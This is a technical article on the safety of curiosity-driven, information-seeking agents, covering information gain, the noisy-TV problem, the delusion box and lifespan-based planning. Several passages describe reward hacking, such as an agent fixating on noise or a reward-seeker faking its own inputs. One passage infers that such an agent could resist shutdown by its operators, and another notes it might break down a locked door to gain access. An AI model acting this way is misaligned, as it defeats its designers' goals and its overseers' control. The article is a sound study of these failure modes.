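# The safety of information-seeking agents with fixed and unlimited lifespans

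## What an information-seeking agent is

An information-seeking agent is an artificial agent whose only objective is to learn as much as possible about its environment. It has no task and earns no reward. It would play a game or deliver a parcel only if doing so taught it something, whereas an ordinary agent learns in order to complete such tasks. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed such an agent as fully autonomous, since nobody has to set its tasks or provide its rewards.

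An agent that pursues only knowledge has no direct use for wealth or winning, but it may still be unsafe because some things can be learned only by breaking something. How much the agent will break may depend on whether it has a fixed or unlimited number of steps left in which to learn. Most proven results on this question concern idealised agents, which hold exact probabilities for every hypothesis they consider and plan without error. These results apply to a real system only to the extent that it resembles such an agent.

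### Beliefs and observations

*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes the agent's interaction with its environment as a loop. In each cycle the agent performs an action *a* and then receives an observation *o*. The history *h* is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history.

Behind the observations stands something the agent does not know, which the paper writes θ. It might be the bias of a coin, or a whole table of the chances that a given action in a given place leads to another place. The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible values of θ before it has seen anything. After each observation it revises them by Bayes' rule:

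p(θ | *hao*) = p(θ | *h*) · p(*o* | *ha*; θ) / p(*o* | *ha*)

Each hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the observation. The revised probabilities, called the posterior, serve as the prior for the next round. Only the observation changes the probabilities, not the choice of action itself.

The designer's choice of hypotheses limits what the agent can learn. Sun and colleagues describe an agent whose predictions depend only on whether θ is positive or negative. It will never learn anything about θ except its sign. In the thesis *AIXIJS*, which includes a software demonstration of agents of this family, Aslanides (2016) adds that a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. So "as much as possible about its environment" always means as much as the chosen hypotheses can express.

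### Measuring what an observation teaches

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is the average of −ln p over all outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability p, and −ln p is larger for less likely outcomes. Entropy is measured in nats when using natural logarithms and in bits when using base 2. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution *q* lies from another, *p*:

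KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(x) ln [ *q*(x) / *p*(x) ]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Information gain is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far an observation has moved the agent's beliefs. Before acting, the agent cannot know which observation will come, so it averages the gain over the observations it thinks possible. An information-seeking agent aims to maximize this average, called the expected information gain, over the steps that count.

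Some texts, such as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), instead define information gain as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. The two definitions agree on average but can differ on a single observation. Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to one hypothesis and 10% to its rival, and an unexpected observation makes them equally likely. The agent's entropy has risen by 0.368 nats, so it has lost information by the entropy definition, but it has gained 0.511 nats by the KL definition. The KL definition fits ordinary speech better here, since an agent that finds out it was too confident has learned something.

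A coin shows how all this works. Take first a coin that the agent knows to be fair. Each toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two outcomes can have. Yet the agent has no open question about the coin, the toss leaves its beliefs where they were, and the information gain is zero on this toss and on every later one. (An entropy-seeking agent, which seeks observations it cannot predict whether or not they teach it anything, would happily go on tossing.)

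A coin may instead have an unknown bias, where θ is the chance of heads and the agent's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Heads and tails are still equally likely on the first toss, so its entropy is again 0.693 nats. Some of this entropy now comes from ignorance of θ, which the toss can reduce. The rest is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew θ. That uncertainty is zero for a coin that always lands heads and 0.693 nats for a fair coin, and its average over the prior is exactly 0.5 nats. The agent therefore expects to learn the remaining 0.193 nats from the toss. Calculating the information gain directly gives the same figure. After heads, the posterior density is 2θ, and its KL divergence from the uniform prior is ln 2 − ½. By symmetry, the divergence after tails is the same.

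The agent expects to learn less from the second toss. If the first came up heads, it now thinks heads is twice as likely as tails. Another head would bring it 0.072 nats and a tail 0.265, so it expects 0.137. Sun and colleagues prove a bound for a wider class of priors that puts the expected gain from the next toss of this coin below 1/(2(*t* + 2)) nats after *t* tosses, which is less than 0.005 after a hundred. The expected gain never reaches zero, but an agent that could learn more from something else will have left the coin long before then.

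### Worlds that the agent's actions change

Most work on choosing informative experiments has been limited to cases where an experiment doesn't change the thing being studied, such as tossing a coin. Sun and colleagues study what they call dynamic environments, where an action changes the state of the environment and so affects what the agent can learn next. For example, an agent that walks through a door can see the new room but can no longer see the one it left.

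People also call a world "dynamic" when it changes by itself, so the two senses need separate names. In a changing environment, the rules or contents shift over time whatever the agent does. The environments of Sun and colleagues are dynamic but not changing, because the agent moves about while the probabilities it is trying to learn stay fixed. The reverse is true in *A decade of airborne electromagnetic surveying Lake Menindee (Australia)* (2026), which covers years of varying water levels. The survey aircraft does not affect the water level, but an old survey can still go out of date. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) covers every environment with computable probabilities, including changing ones. An agent with such a wide set of hypotheses can treat change as another regularity to discover, provided that the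 change follows a computable law.

How far ahead an agent looks matters once its actions have consequences. The horizon is the number of future steps that count in its objective. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) uses a finite lifetime *m* and counts information up to and including step *m*. A horizon is different from a lifespan. An operator may switch an agent off at step T even though its objective counts gains beyond T, and that agent could plan quite differently from one whose objective also ends at T.

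A designer can also give later gains less weight, rather than ignore all gains after a fixed step. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies the value of a gain once for every step of delay. Sun and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that something forces the agent out of the environment. Cohen and colleagues use the term "effective horizon" for the point after which only some small share of the total weight remains. If that share is one per cent, the effective horizon is 44 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 459 steps for a γ of 0.99. The agent mostly ignores whatever happens after that, including damage from its earlier actions.

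An agent can do permanent damage, for example by entering a trap, which is a set of states it cannot leave. In an ergodic environment, the agent can reach every state from every other, so it can undo every mistake. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, tested a curious agent in a small ergodic world with ten states and ten actions. In each of the first nine states, nine actions leave the agent where it is and the tenth moves it to the next state. In the last state, every action moves it to one of the ten states at random. If no action led out of the last state, that state would be a trap, and an agent that had visited only the first nine states could not tell from its experience which version of the world it was in.

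Cohen and colleagues object that much of the field assumes ergodic environments, where every mistake is reversible, and that this assumption rules out danger from the start. They argue that an algorithm designed for well-behaved noise usually does only a little worse on real noise, but one designed for reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake can't be undone.

### Curiosity as a means and as the whole objective

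Most curious machines seek information as a means to another goal. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a program that works out which variables cause which by asking a human expert the questions whose answers it expects to shift its beliefs most. Its purpose is to produce a causal graph, and a badly chosen question can at worst waste the expert's time. Agents that seek reward also use curiosity. Cohen and colleagues describe one called BayesExp, which explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. During a burst it behaves just like an information-seeking agent, and afterwards it returns to collecting reward. The threshold falls over time, but if the agent's prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the bursts grow rarer.

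Reward-seeking agents face a dilemma between using what they know and finding out more. An information-seeking agent does not, because gaining information is its whole objective. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau describes this as "exploration is exploitation". This simplifies the theory, but it also removes a restraint that matters for safety. A reward-seeker will forgo an interesting experiment if running it would lose enough reward, whereas a pure information-seeker will forgo one only for the sake of other information. Results about one kind of agent therefore do not carry over to the other without argument.

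Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's theory of communication to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. The Lake Menindee paper still uses his measure, written as the average KL divergence of posterior from prior. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, applied curiosity to a machine that acts. He defined it as the desire to improve a model that predicts how the environment reacts, and rewarded the controller for making that model more reliable. The controller could also receive an outside reward. Storck and colleagues then dropped the outside task and used information gain, measured in several ways, as the only reward. In their ten-state world, the curious agent began far behind random search because it took a while to find where there was anything to learn. After 262,144 experiments,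 its model had about a third of the error left under random search. In 2011 Sun and colleagues worked out the best plan for an agent with a fixed lifespan, and Orseau extended pure knowledge-seeking to very general environments, though at first only deterministic ones.

### What "safe" could mean

Storck and colleagues remarked that one can always design an environment where curiosity may "kill the cat", referring to the agent's own performance. Someone who asks whether such an agent is safe may want to know whether it will destroy itself, whether it will harm people, or whether anyone could stop it. An answer to one of these questions can be useless, or worse, as an answer to another.

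Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, such as its own destruction. In the extreme case, every observation inside the trap is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing left to learn there. Cohen and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic result, but for agents that learn to collect reward and explore enough to become optimal in any environment.

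Neither result concerns harm to people. Suppose an experiment kills a bystander. The states in which the bystander is dead form a trap in the formal sense, since no action leads out of them. But the agent can go on observing there almost as well as before, so its reason for avoiding a featureless cell hardly applies, and nothing else in its objective counts the death as a loss. The agent would hold back only if the living person were a more valuable source of information than the experiment.

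Stopping the agent is even harder to reconcile with its objective, because being switched off would look to the agent much like the featureless cell. The caution that protects it from traps could then make it resist its operators. This is an inference, not part of the 2013 theorem, and it depends on whether the agent's hypotheses include its own end. In the usual mathematics, the agent's reasoning takes place outside the environment, and nothing in the environment can affect it. Orseau pointed out in the interview that the agent can still foresee an anvil falling on its body and destroying its sensors and any means to act. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, went further and made the agent's code part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it, a condition they called "mortality".

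## Which kinds of information the objective rewards

Researchers have used "curiosity" to name at least four quantities that an agent can maximize: the error of its predictions, the entropy of what it expects to observe, the information it expects to gain, and its progress in compressing what it has already observed. In a world without chance, the four often lead to similar behavior. The behavior differs near a source of pure noise, such as a screen of random pixels, which some curious agents will watch forever. Anyone arguing that a curious agent is safe or dangerous therefore has to specify which quantity it maximizes.

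### Four objectives called curiosity

The simplest objective pays the agent for predicting badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward for an observation as its surprisal, which is large when the agent's model gave that observation a low probability:

reward = −ln p(*o* | *ha*)

An agent usually predicts worst in the places it has visited least, so this reward draws it to unfamiliar places. Burda and colleagues point out that the agent will also seek out the most random transitions it can find, because even with a perfect model, its average reward for a random transition equals that transition's entropy.

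The entropy-seeking agent that Orseau proposed in 2011 plans for surprise in advance. For a single step it maximizes

H(*o* | *ha*) = −Σ p(*o* | *ha*) ln p(*o* | *ha*)

where p(*o* | *ha*) averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. For a longer plan the sum runs over whole sequences of observations up to the horizon. This objective works well in a deterministic world. If every hypothesis predicts one definite observation, the agent can be unsure what it will see only because it is unsure which hypothesis is true. Once chance enters, the agent can also be unsure because the world is noisy, and the formula counts both kinds of uncertainty alike.

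The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues (2013) counts only uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Its objective for a single step is

expected information gain = Σ p(*θ* | *h*) Σ p(*o* | *ha*; *θ*) ln [ p(*o* | *ha*; *θ*) / p(*o* | *ha*) ]

with the outer sum over hypotheses and the inner sum over observations. The fraction compares what one hypothesis predicts with what all of them predict together. If every hypothesis agrees that a screen shows random pixels, each fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent expects to gain nothing from watching. The formula equals the entropy H(*o* | *ha*) minus the average entropy that the hypotheses themselves predict, which is how the coin of unknown bias came to be worth 0.193 nats rather than 0.693. An agent that doesn't yet know whether the screen is random will watch it only until something else offers more.

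Compression progress measures how much better the agent's model has become at describing what the agent has already seen. Any model that assigns probabilities can compress a record, because likely events can have short codes. Write L(model, *h*) for the code length of the history *h*, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives to it. The reward for an update is then

L(old model, *h*) − L(new model, *h*)

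Schmidhuber set out this idea in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010). Neither an old nor a new model can compress random pixels, so a good learner makes no lasting progress on them and looks elsewhere. Compression progress differs from information gain because an agent can make it without observing anything new, by thinking for longer and discovering a pattern in its old records. An ideal Bayesian agent has already drawn every conclusion from its records, so it can gain information only from new observations.

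### The noisy TV

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment about agents that seek prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Schmidhuber's first formulation, which used prediction errors directly as rewards. His first remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time. Prediction error later became widely used again anyway, partly because it takes little compute and works well in many games.

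Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version of their agent scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, although it was not rewarded for points. In *Super Mario Bros.* a purely curious agent found 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that players who seek novelty do well. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that the emulator began cycling through random background colors and stopped responding.

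Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-TV problem in the games, so they created one in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way, or do nothing. An agent with only an outside reward for reaching the goal never found it. Agents with an added reward for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents also had the outside reward to draw them away from the TV, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an agent driven only by curiosity, which would have had less reason to leave.

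The remote control matters because some of these agents measured prediction error only on certain features of an image. Their designers trained a network to predict which action had led from one image to the next, and used the features it learned. These features can filter out things the agent doesn't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, but not a screen that the agent scrambles with the remote. Other remedies are also partial. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the TV as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. According to the paper, a curiosity bonus that withstands a TV flipping between a few preset images may still trap the agent forever in front of one that steps through an infinite set of new images.

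Burda and colleagues note that the noisy-TV problem can also arise without true randomness, when the agent has a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a restricted view of the environment. For a small enough model, a busy street is as unpredictable as a noisy TV.

### Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared an information-seeking agent with two entropy-seeking agents. All three had the same hypotheses and planning method, and differed only in their objectives. The information-seeking agent maximized the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. The entropy-seeking agents pursued observations to which they assigned a low probability, p. The "Shannon" agent sought high values of −ln p, and the "Square" agent sought high values of −p.

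The agents explored a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. Each could see only whether the four adjacent tiles were walls, and received a reward signal that it could observe but had no reason to increase. A single tile, the dispenser, paid out at random, with a probability of 0.75 on each step that the agent spent there. The rest of the maze was deterministic. In one setup the agent knew the layout and had to learn only where the dispenser was. In the other it had to learn the layout too, and it treated each tile as a separate question. The thesis by Aslanides gives the share of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, as a mean over 50 runs with one standard deviation:

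| Agent | Layout known | Layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking (Square) | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon) | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

When the agents knew the layout, they had nothing left to learn once they found the dispenser. The entropy-seeking agents then stayed on the dispenser, the only remaining source of randomness. The information-seeking agent expected to gain nothing from any action, so it chose at random and wandered into a few more tiles. Its advantage in this setup therefore came at least partly from moving at random. When the layout was unknown, the information-seeking agent could still learn something from each unvisited tile, and it had covered over 90% of the maze after 100 steps.

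Aslanides also placed a tile that produced random observations next to the starting position. Both entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

The gap between the two entropy-seeking agents comes from a practical problem with the planner, which had to be given the largest possible reward. The Shannon agent's reward, −ln p, has no upper limit, so the programmer had to guess one. The agent planned badly when the guess was too high and kept seeking ever less likely events when it was too low.

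These agents were also far from ideal. They looked only six steps ahead, sampled 600 possible futures for each decision and, when the layout was unknown, used a simplified substitute for the entropy of their beliefs. When the layout was known, the entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than an agent designed to maximize reward, and this result remains unexplained. The only source of noise was also the only source of reward, which helped them, but Aslanides had expected the reward-seeker's score to be an upper limit and considered a planning bug possible but unlikely. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but the behavior at the noise tile follows directly from the formulas.

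### What the agent's hypotheses leave out

An agent can only seek information about things its hypotheses can express. This is why the information-seeking agent in the known maze could begin to wander before it had visited the whole maze. An observer might have thought it content or harmless, but with a richer set of hypotheses the same agent would have kept exploring.

Noise can also look informative to an agent whose hypotheses don't include the true one. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the agent's beliefs drift back and forth without settling. In 10,000 tosses they return to even odds about 80 times on average, and the returns become rarer but never stop. Each time, the agent expects to gain 0.020 nats from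 the next toss, although neither hypothesis is true. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their agent every computable stochastic environment as a hypothesis, so that one of them is true if the world is computable. No real system can have such a set, so their result that the agent doesn't treat noise as information doesn't automatically carry over to an agent with a limited model.

The hypotheses also determine what counts as noise. Suppose a thousand sealed boxes each contain a coin. Opening a box to see whether its coin shows heads yields 0.693 nats, because the answer is a lasting fact about the world that the agent didn't know. Tossing a known fair coin yields nothing, even though the tosses could produce the same sequence of heads and tails as the boxes. The same problem arises with the TV that steps through endless new images. If an information-seeking agent's hypotheses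 treat each image as a permanent feature of the TV, the agent can watch forever and learn something from every image.

An information-seeking agent can avoid noise without pursuing important knowledge. A nat of information about the contents of a box counts for as much as a nat about the laws of physics. The agent would prefer to study physics only if it expected to gain more nats from doing so within its horizon.

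### Influence as a separate objective

Some researchers build agents to maximize empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Like curiosity, empowerment needs no external reward. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) treats empowerment and knowledge-seeking as alternative objectives that a designer can give the same agent while leaving its methods of inference and action selection largely unchanged.

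Both use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. They apply it to different things:

information gain = I(*θ*; future observations), for a given plan

empowerment = max I(actions; future observations)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Suppose an agent sits at a panel of eight switches, each controlling one lamp, and knows exactly how the panel works. It can produce 256 patterns, so its empowerment is 8 bits, but flipping the switches teaches it nothing. An agent with a telescope bolted in place may learn something every night, but none of its actions changes what it sees, so its empowerment is zero.

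An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks influence directly, while an information-seeking agent has a use for influence only where it leads to more information. Anyone arguing that curiosity leads to power therefore has to show that influence would bring the agent more information.

### The delusion box

An agent might also falsify its own observations, which is a more serious worry than noise. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this with a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the environment and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent can also choose a program for the box that changes the real observation into any other. A reward-seeking agent can program the box to show the highest possible reward at every step, and then has no need to achieve anything outside the box.

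Aslanides built a maze with a simple version of this incentive. One tile let a reward-seeking agent alter its own inputs so that all of them carried the maximum reward. The agent searched normally for the dispenser until the tile came within its six-step planning range, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because only the real environment can answer questions about the real environment. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the point precisely. If *d* is the program in the box and the agent knows *d*, then

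I(*θ*; *d*(*o*)) ≤ I(*θ*; *o*)

A program cannot add information about the world to the observation it receives. If it replaces every view with the same picture of a distant galaxy, the agent already knows what it will see and learns nothing. A program that scrambles the observation reversibly only preserves the information already there. The agent might try the box a few times to learn how it works, but after that it would do at least as well by looking at the world directly.

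The inequality protects an agent only if the agent knows that the box exists and what its program does. An agent whose hypotheses leave out the box could mistake the box's output for discoveries about the world. If the agent is entropy-seeking, the box must also have no source of randomness, because random output would give the agent what it maximizes. In all cases, the box must alter only the observations, not the agent's beliefs or the calculation of its reward.

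That last condition matters if the agent can write to its own memory, because it could then erase what it knows and learn it again. If the objective adds up reductions in entropy, erasing a fact loses as much as relearning it gains, so the total is zero. If the objective instead adds up the KL divergence at every change of belief, both count as gains, and the agent could repeat the cycle forever. A careful designer would count only changes caused by new observations, but Ring and Orseau's argument about observations doesn't by itself rule out this kind of self-deception.

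### When the agent only estimates its information gain

An agent with a neural network has no exact posterior, so it must pursue an estimate of what it is learning. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several such estimates on a 30 × 30 grid. In the left half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the right half, a cell showed new random pixels on every visit. The agent started on the random side of the boundary and could walk anywhere for 35,000 steps, while a network learned to predict the pixels. The experimenters then measured the network's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

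| What the agent maximized | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.348 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.858 |
| Error above the true level of noise | 1.736 |

A network that guessed one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent that pursued prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid.

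One-step learning progress is similar to compression progress but takes less computation. It measures the error on a single observation before and after the network trains on it, and rewards the difference. It did worse than random movement, although it ought to ignore noise. One possible reason is that training on an observation can reduce the error on it without improving later predictions. If a model moves its prediction one tenth of the way towards each new observation, its error on that observation always falls by a tenth, even when the observation is pure noise. The apparent progress is therefore a tenth of the prediction error. Checking the new model against the whole history would expose the mistake, but Bhaskara and Wang note that the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of steps.

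Training on a new observation can make a network worse at predicting old ones. The one-step progress reward doesn't subtract anything for this forgetting, but the agent receives more reward when it returns to the old material and relearns it. An agent could in principle be rewarded many times for learning the same thing, much like the agent that erases its own memory.

Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain at each place after learning. The agent's reward is the current error minus this estimate. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps going back, and each visit provides another example for correcting the estimate. Within 400 steps, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value. The agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for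 random movement and 95.3% for an agent given the true noise level.

This result is encouraging for learned curiosity, but it comes from one small grid where the random cells stayed in the same place. The agent's self-correction depends on returning to noise that the critic has already seen or can recognize, so a device that kept producing unfamiliar kinds of noise might prevent it. The grid contained no delusion box, so we can only infer how the result applies to Ring and Orseau's argument. They argue that false observations carry no extra information about the world. That doesn't guarantee that a trained estimate of information will always be low for false observations, and an agent that maximizes the estimate has a reason to find the places where it is too high.

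### Information gain in the training of language models

Developers now train language-model agents with rewards for information gain, but as a means of completing a task. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train models that search for documents while answering a question. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't distinguish useful searches from useless ones in the same attempt, so their method, InfoReasoner, also rewards individual searches based on their information gain.

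To value a search, the method samples several answers from the model without the retrieved document and several more with it. A separate language model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. The probability of each group serves as an estimate of the model's beliefs. The obvious reward would be the fall in the entropy of these beliefs, but Hu and colleagues point out that this also rewards a model for becoming confidently wrong. They use the correct answer instead:

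reward = ln p(correct answer | with document) − ln p(correct answer | without document)

Suppose the model is evenly split between a right and a wrong answer, and a misleading document leaves it 95% sure of the wrong one. The entropy of its beliefs falls by 0.495 nats, and the KL divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones is also 0.495 nats, so either definition of information gain would reward the search. The reward based on the correct answer is −2.303, so training discourages the search.

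Hu and colleagues combine this reward with one for the accuracy of the final answer. They tested the method on seven question-answering benchmarks, a set of mathematics problems and a longer web-search task, and report an average improvement of up to 5.4% over strong methods that also retrieve documents. The resulting model learns to look for documents that help with the question it has been given. It isn't rewarded for pursuing unrelated facts, so it isn't an information-seeking agent in the sense of Orseau and colleagues.

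The method requires the correct answer during training. That answer isn't available when an agent is sent to learn about an unknown environment, so the designer can't use this correction. The agent's reward has to come from its own beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

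## Planning for information when actions change the world

In a dynamic environment, the most informative action now may lead to a place with little left to learn. The agent therefore has to compare whole sequences of actions, including some that yield little information at first. Sun and colleagues derived the best plan for an ideal agent with a fixed lifespan. They also derived a less computationally demanding method for agents that cannot compute this plan.

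### Adding up expected gains

Suppose a history *h* grows into a longer history *h′* and then into a still longer one, *h″*. Write g(*h′* ‖ *h*) for the information gain between the first two. The whole derivation rests on one identity:

E[ g(*h″* ‖ *h*) ] = g(*h′* ‖ *h*) + E[ g(*h″* ‖ *h′*) ]

Here E is an average over everything that might happen between *h′* and *h″*, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The identity follows from two facts. First, an agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. After one head from the coin of unknown bias, for example, the agent gives heads a chance of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, and these average to 2/3 when weighted by their probabilities. Likewise, the possible posterior probabilities of any hypothesis average to its current probability. Second, the KL divergence averages the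 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Over two stages these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add.

The gains add up only on average. For two tosses of the coin, in nats:

| Result | Probability | Sum of the two gains | Gain measured from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side twice | 2/3 | 0.265 | 0.432 |
| One head and one tail | 1/3 | 0.458 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 0.330 | 0.330 |

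If the second toss differs from the first, the agent gains 0.265 nats measured from its beliefs just before that toss. But its gain measured from the prior falls from 0.193 to 0.125 nats, because the second result moves its beliefs back towards the prior.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 samples from a source whose three outcomes have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The learner starts fairly confident that the three are equally likely, as if it had seen 50 samples evenly divided among them. In their graph, the sum of the one-step gains only rises, while the gain measured from the prior fluctuates. With these settings the one-step gains should total about 3 nats, but the final beliefs lie about 11 nats from the prior. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between beliefs, so many small steps in one direction add up to much less than a single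 step covering the same distance.

An agent can therefore add up gains while planning, but a designer who adds up the gains afterwards doesn't get the distance the agent has moved from its prior. Sun and colleagues also warn that the identity may not hold for other measures of learning. For example, Storck and colleagues rewarded an agent for the absolute change in its estimated probabilities. An agent whose estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and back is then rewarded for two changes of 0.1, although its estimate has ended where it began.

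### The recursion and Proposition 1

Write ḡ(*a* ‖ *h*) for the expected information gain of a single action *a*, averaged over the observations that might follow. Suppose the agent has τ actions left, including this one. Because expected gains add up, the value of the action is

q_τ(*h*, *a*) = ḡ(*a* ‖ *h*) + Σ p(*o* | *ha*) v_{τ−1}(*hao*)

v_τ(*h*) = max over *a* of q_τ(*h*, *a*), with v₀ = 0

The sum runs over the possible observations *o*. The curiosity value of an action is its immediate expected gain plus the expected curiosity value of the situation it leads to, with one step fewer remaining. The agent can calculate these values by working backwards. With one action left, it takes the most informative one. With two left, it knows what it would do after each possible observation, so it can value the first action. It repeats this calculation for each additional step.

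Proposition 1 states that no policy does better. For every policy π, every history and every number of remaining steps,

v_τ(*h*) ≥ v_τ^π(*h*)

where the right-hand side is the gain the agent would expect from following π. An agent with a lifespan of T steps should therefore choose, at step *t*, the action with the highest value of q_{T−t+1}. (The paper writes T − *t*, but an agent about to perform action *t* still has T − *t* + 1 actions to go.) The proof adds one step at a time. If the rule is already the best for τ remaining steps, then choosing the best first action before them makes it the best for τ + 1. The agent cannot change what it has already learned, so maximizing the gain still to come also maximizes the expected gain of its whole life, measured from its original prior.

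"Best" here means best according to the agent's own probabilities. An agent with a poor prior can follow the proposition exactly and learn little.

The recursion looks like the standard equation for planning with rewards, but here the rewards change as the agent collects data. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) notes that information gain depends on the data collected so far, so the same action in the same state of the environment can yield a lot of information at first and none later. Sun and colleagues handle this by assigning values to histories rather than to states of the environment, since the history determines the agent's beliefs. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same approach for reward-seeking agents, which plan in a larger decision process whose states include their beliefs.

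### Staying or leaving

Suppose an agent learns 0.2 nats per step in its current room. It would learn 0.5 nats per step in another room, but walking there takes three steps, during which it learns nothing. Both rates stay constant, as they might if the agent opened another sealed box at each step. With τ steps left, staying yields 0.2τ nats. Leaving at once yields 0.5(τ − 3) nats, or nothing if three or fewer steps remain.

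| Steps left | Stay | Leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Leaving yields more information than staying only when more than five steps remain. The recursion gives the same answer. With six steps left, an agent that leaves gains nothing for three steps and then 0.5 nats in each of the other three, for a total of 1.5. An agent that stays gains 0.2 nats now and at most 1.0 over the remaining five steps, for a total of at most 1.2. Waiting before leaving doesn't help, because each step of delay replaces a gain of 0.5 nats with one of 0.2.

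A long lifespan makes an agent far-sighted only if the agent can also plan that far ahead. An agent that looks only one step ahead expects to learn 0.2 nats by staying and 0 by leaving, so it never leaves. Over 1,000 steps it learns 200 nats, when it could have learned 498.5. An agent that looks four steps ahead also stays, and one that looks five steps ahead is indifferent between staying and leaving.

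The three steps of the walk give the agent no information themselves, and it takes them only because of where they lead. The recursion would assign the same value to three steps spent breaking down a locked door, if they also taught the agent nothing and gave access to the same room. An agent that cares only about information can therefore plan actions that nobody would describe as curious.

### The cost of looking ahead

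Exact planning requires the agent to consider every possible observation after every possible action, at every step. With n_a actions and n_o observations, the work for a plan of τ steps grows as (n_o n_a)^τ. Two actions and two observations give about a million sequences for ten steps and about a trillion for twenty. With two actions and 60 observations, a 50-step plan involves about 10¹⁰⁴ sequences.

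Updating the beliefs can also take too much computation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats Bayesian information gain as the theoretically optimal objective for curiosity, but calls the inference it requires generally intractable and looks for substitutes that need less computation. Most methods for planning for reward that aim at the optimal Bayesian policy also rely on heuristics or approximations, according to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). So Proposition 1 describes what an agent with unlimited computing power would do. A real agent may act differently in ways that matter for safety, for instance because it doesn't foresee a consequence beyond its look-ahead.

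Sun and colleagues propose a shortcut for worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can observe directly. The agent plans as if its beliefs will not change. It assigns each action in each state its current expected gain, treats its current estimates of the transition probabilities as correct, and finds the policy with the highest expected total gain, discounting later gains. It then takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again. The computation needed for each plan grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

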